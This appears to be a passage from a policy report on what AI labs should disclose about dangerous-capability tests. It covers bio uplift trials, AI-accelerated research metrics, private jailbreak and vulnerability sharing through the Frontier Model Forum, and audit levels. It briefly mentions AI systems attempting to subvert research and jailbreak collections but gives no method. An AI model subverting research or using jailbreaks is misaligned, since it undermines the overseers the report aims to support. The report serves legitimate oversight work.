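A lab can run a trial, often called an uplift study, to test whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. One group works on related tasks with the model and the internet, a comparison group has only the internet, and experts grade the results. A claim that the model gives no meaningful help depends heavily on such a trial, but publishing the tasks and the best answers might teach someone a dangerous skill.

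Publishing the trial's size reveals nothing dangerous and helps readers interpret the result. A reader who sees only "no significant uplift" can't tell whether the trial was reassuring or too small to detect an effect. Suppose each group has 20 people, and four succeed without the model (20%) while seven succeed with it (35%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval from about −12 to +42. The lab could accurately report that it found no statistically significant effect, although the data would also fit a model that triples a novice's chance of success. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 24 points, and the effect would be statistically significant.

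For an uplift study, the Forum would publish the participants' expertise, their experience with the model, the comparison group's performance and the study's limitations, but keep the detailed methods private or within trusted networks. This division is sensible, but a lab should also publish the number of participants, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform at its best. Experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish the techniques for improving a model's performance. The Forum suggests that a lab could instead give the number of hours spent on them.

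No single reviewer has to see everything. A statistician can check the analysis from anonymous scores without reading the tasks, while a biosecurity specialist can judge whether the tasks resemble real weapons work. The lab can name both reviewers and say what each saw. Some tasks may stay dangerous to publish for decades, so they need regular review instead of a publication date.

The result can affect how much a lab wants to publish. According to the Forum, some experts want more transparency when a lab claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a lab whose model has crossed a threshold may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. There are good safety reasons for withholding those details, but doing so makes a sparse report a sign of bad news, and it lets a lab with a weak study claim that it left out details as a precaution.

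A lab can reduce this problem by choosing its report's headings before the trial begins, then filling in each one or marking it as redacted, whatever the result. It could start from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, which has 28 criteria in six categories for reports on chemical and biological tests. The first version focuses on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), so it would need some additions to cover a trial with people.

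### A measurement of how fast AI speeds up research

Labs' safety policies set thresholds for how much AI accelerates the labs' own research, so a claim that a lab is below its threshold depends on the measurement of that acceleration. Governments and safety teams can prepare for the acceleration if they know about it, although nobody can patch it like a software flaw. The main concern about publishing the measurement is that rivals will learn how to speed up their own research.

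Chan and colleagues' ratings help to separate the figures that could teach a rival something from those that mostly couldn't.

| Measurement | Sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues | What a lab could publish |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Low | The scores and the test conditions |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Low | The questions, response rate and spread of answers |
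| Reduction in the computing power needed for a given score | Low to moderate | A yearly figure, or an industry average |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate | A range |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | The number at each level of severity |
| Division of computing power between activities | High | The direction of change, with figures after a delay |

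Labs already publish some less sensitive figures. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. They also identify four disclosures they think would bring large benefits at little risk. One is the share of changes to a lab's training process that a human expert reviews. If that share falls as research speeds up, readers have reason to doubt that people are keeping control, even without seeing any training metrics.

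Industry-wide figures protect individual companies, but they can hide the lab that matters most. If five labs' research is moving 1.2 times as fast as before and a sixth lab's is moving three times as fast, the average is only 1.5. Governments could use that average to follow the industry, but an evaluator would need the sixth lab's private data to check whether that lab had crossed its own threshold.

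The evaluator could then publish the method, the period covered, the number of interviews, a range for the speed-up and whether that range includes the lab's threshold. It could also list the types of evidence the lab redacted and state whether that evidence supported a higher or lower figure. Anthropic's August risk report would have given readers a more accurate picture if it had included these details.

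Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a lab moving computing power into internal research could push its rivals to do the same. That is a good reason to delay publishing figures on computing power. But plans for computing power go out of date quickly, so a figure from spring 2026 will probably be of little use to a rival by 2028. A lab that wants to withhold it for longer should have to explain why.

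### Private sharing between labs

Labs can also warn each other without telling the public. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

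The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. They had also prepared guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no examples and did not say how many warnings members had sent or how quickly anyone had acted on them.

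The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either. The commenter thinks labs' legal and communications staff might let researchers share safety work with other labs more readily than with the public, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. Private sharing could therefore help spread work that would otherwise stay inside one company. But alignment methods don't clearly fall into any of the agreement's three categories, even though they're among the most valuable things labs could share.

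When a jailbreak affects several labs, sharing it privately is much better than silence and often better than publishing it immediately. But sharing through the Forum reaches only some of those labs. xAI, which apparently never answered Barton-Cooper's report, isn't a member. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies, and the case for including them is strong, since an attacker can choose a model from a company that nobody warned.

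Private sharing does almost nothing to make a safety claim more credible, because outsiders can't tell whether a lab told its rivals about a serious flaw or ignored a warning. Each year, the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the typical time members took to pass them on and the share that led to a fix. Attackers would learn very little from these figures.

### Abuse of the "sensitive" label

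Any system that restricts some categories of information lets a lab hide embarrassing evidence in those categories. Several of the proposals make this easier by counting damage to a company's reputation as a risk of disclosure.

Labs could start by ruling out reputation as a reason for redaction. They could also give each restriction an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. Financial auditors have a similar practice. Adverse inference would work well when an auditor asks for a known document and the lab refuses, but not when the auditor doesn't know the document exists.

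A lab can also exaggerate how much its reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to prevent this. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks, rely heavily on what the company tells them and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch a company that publishes only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. A frontier lab can afford either, so if it says outsiders have reviewed its evidence, it should specify the level.

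These measures would reduce abuse but not end it. The proposed arbitrators don't exist yet, and they would need funding from someone who doesn't control them. But labs already withhold evidence as they see fit, so even a loosely enforced system of labels would give readers more information than they have now.

### Reasons not to look

Compulsory disclosure could also make labs less willing to search for problems. A company that must publish every weakness it finds can avoid bad news by running fewer tests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger for reviews of a lab's internal governance. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies will privately share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to a regulator. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but such a rule would still give companies a reason to share less.

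Charnock and colleagues reply partly that laws already require some of these disclosures. That doesn't answer the objection, because a legal duty to disclose might itself discourage labs from looking for weaknesses. Their suggestion of confidential reviews is more persuasive, since a lab can let someone look for weaknesses without expecting news coverage of each one.

Aviation offers some support for this approach. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI labs could similarly report minor failures confidentially but still have to disclose serious incidents. However, the aviation scheme mainly protects individuals, and a company might use the same protection to hide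 a pattern of neglect.

A rule can require labs to test for problems as well as publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues' list includes how a lab has stress-tested its safeguards, so a lab that hasn't tested them would have to admit it or lie. Regulators could set a minimum list of tests and require labs to publish which ones they had completed, but let them share the most dangerous results only with named reviewers. Labs could then no longer avoid bad results by not testing, though they could still test carelessly.
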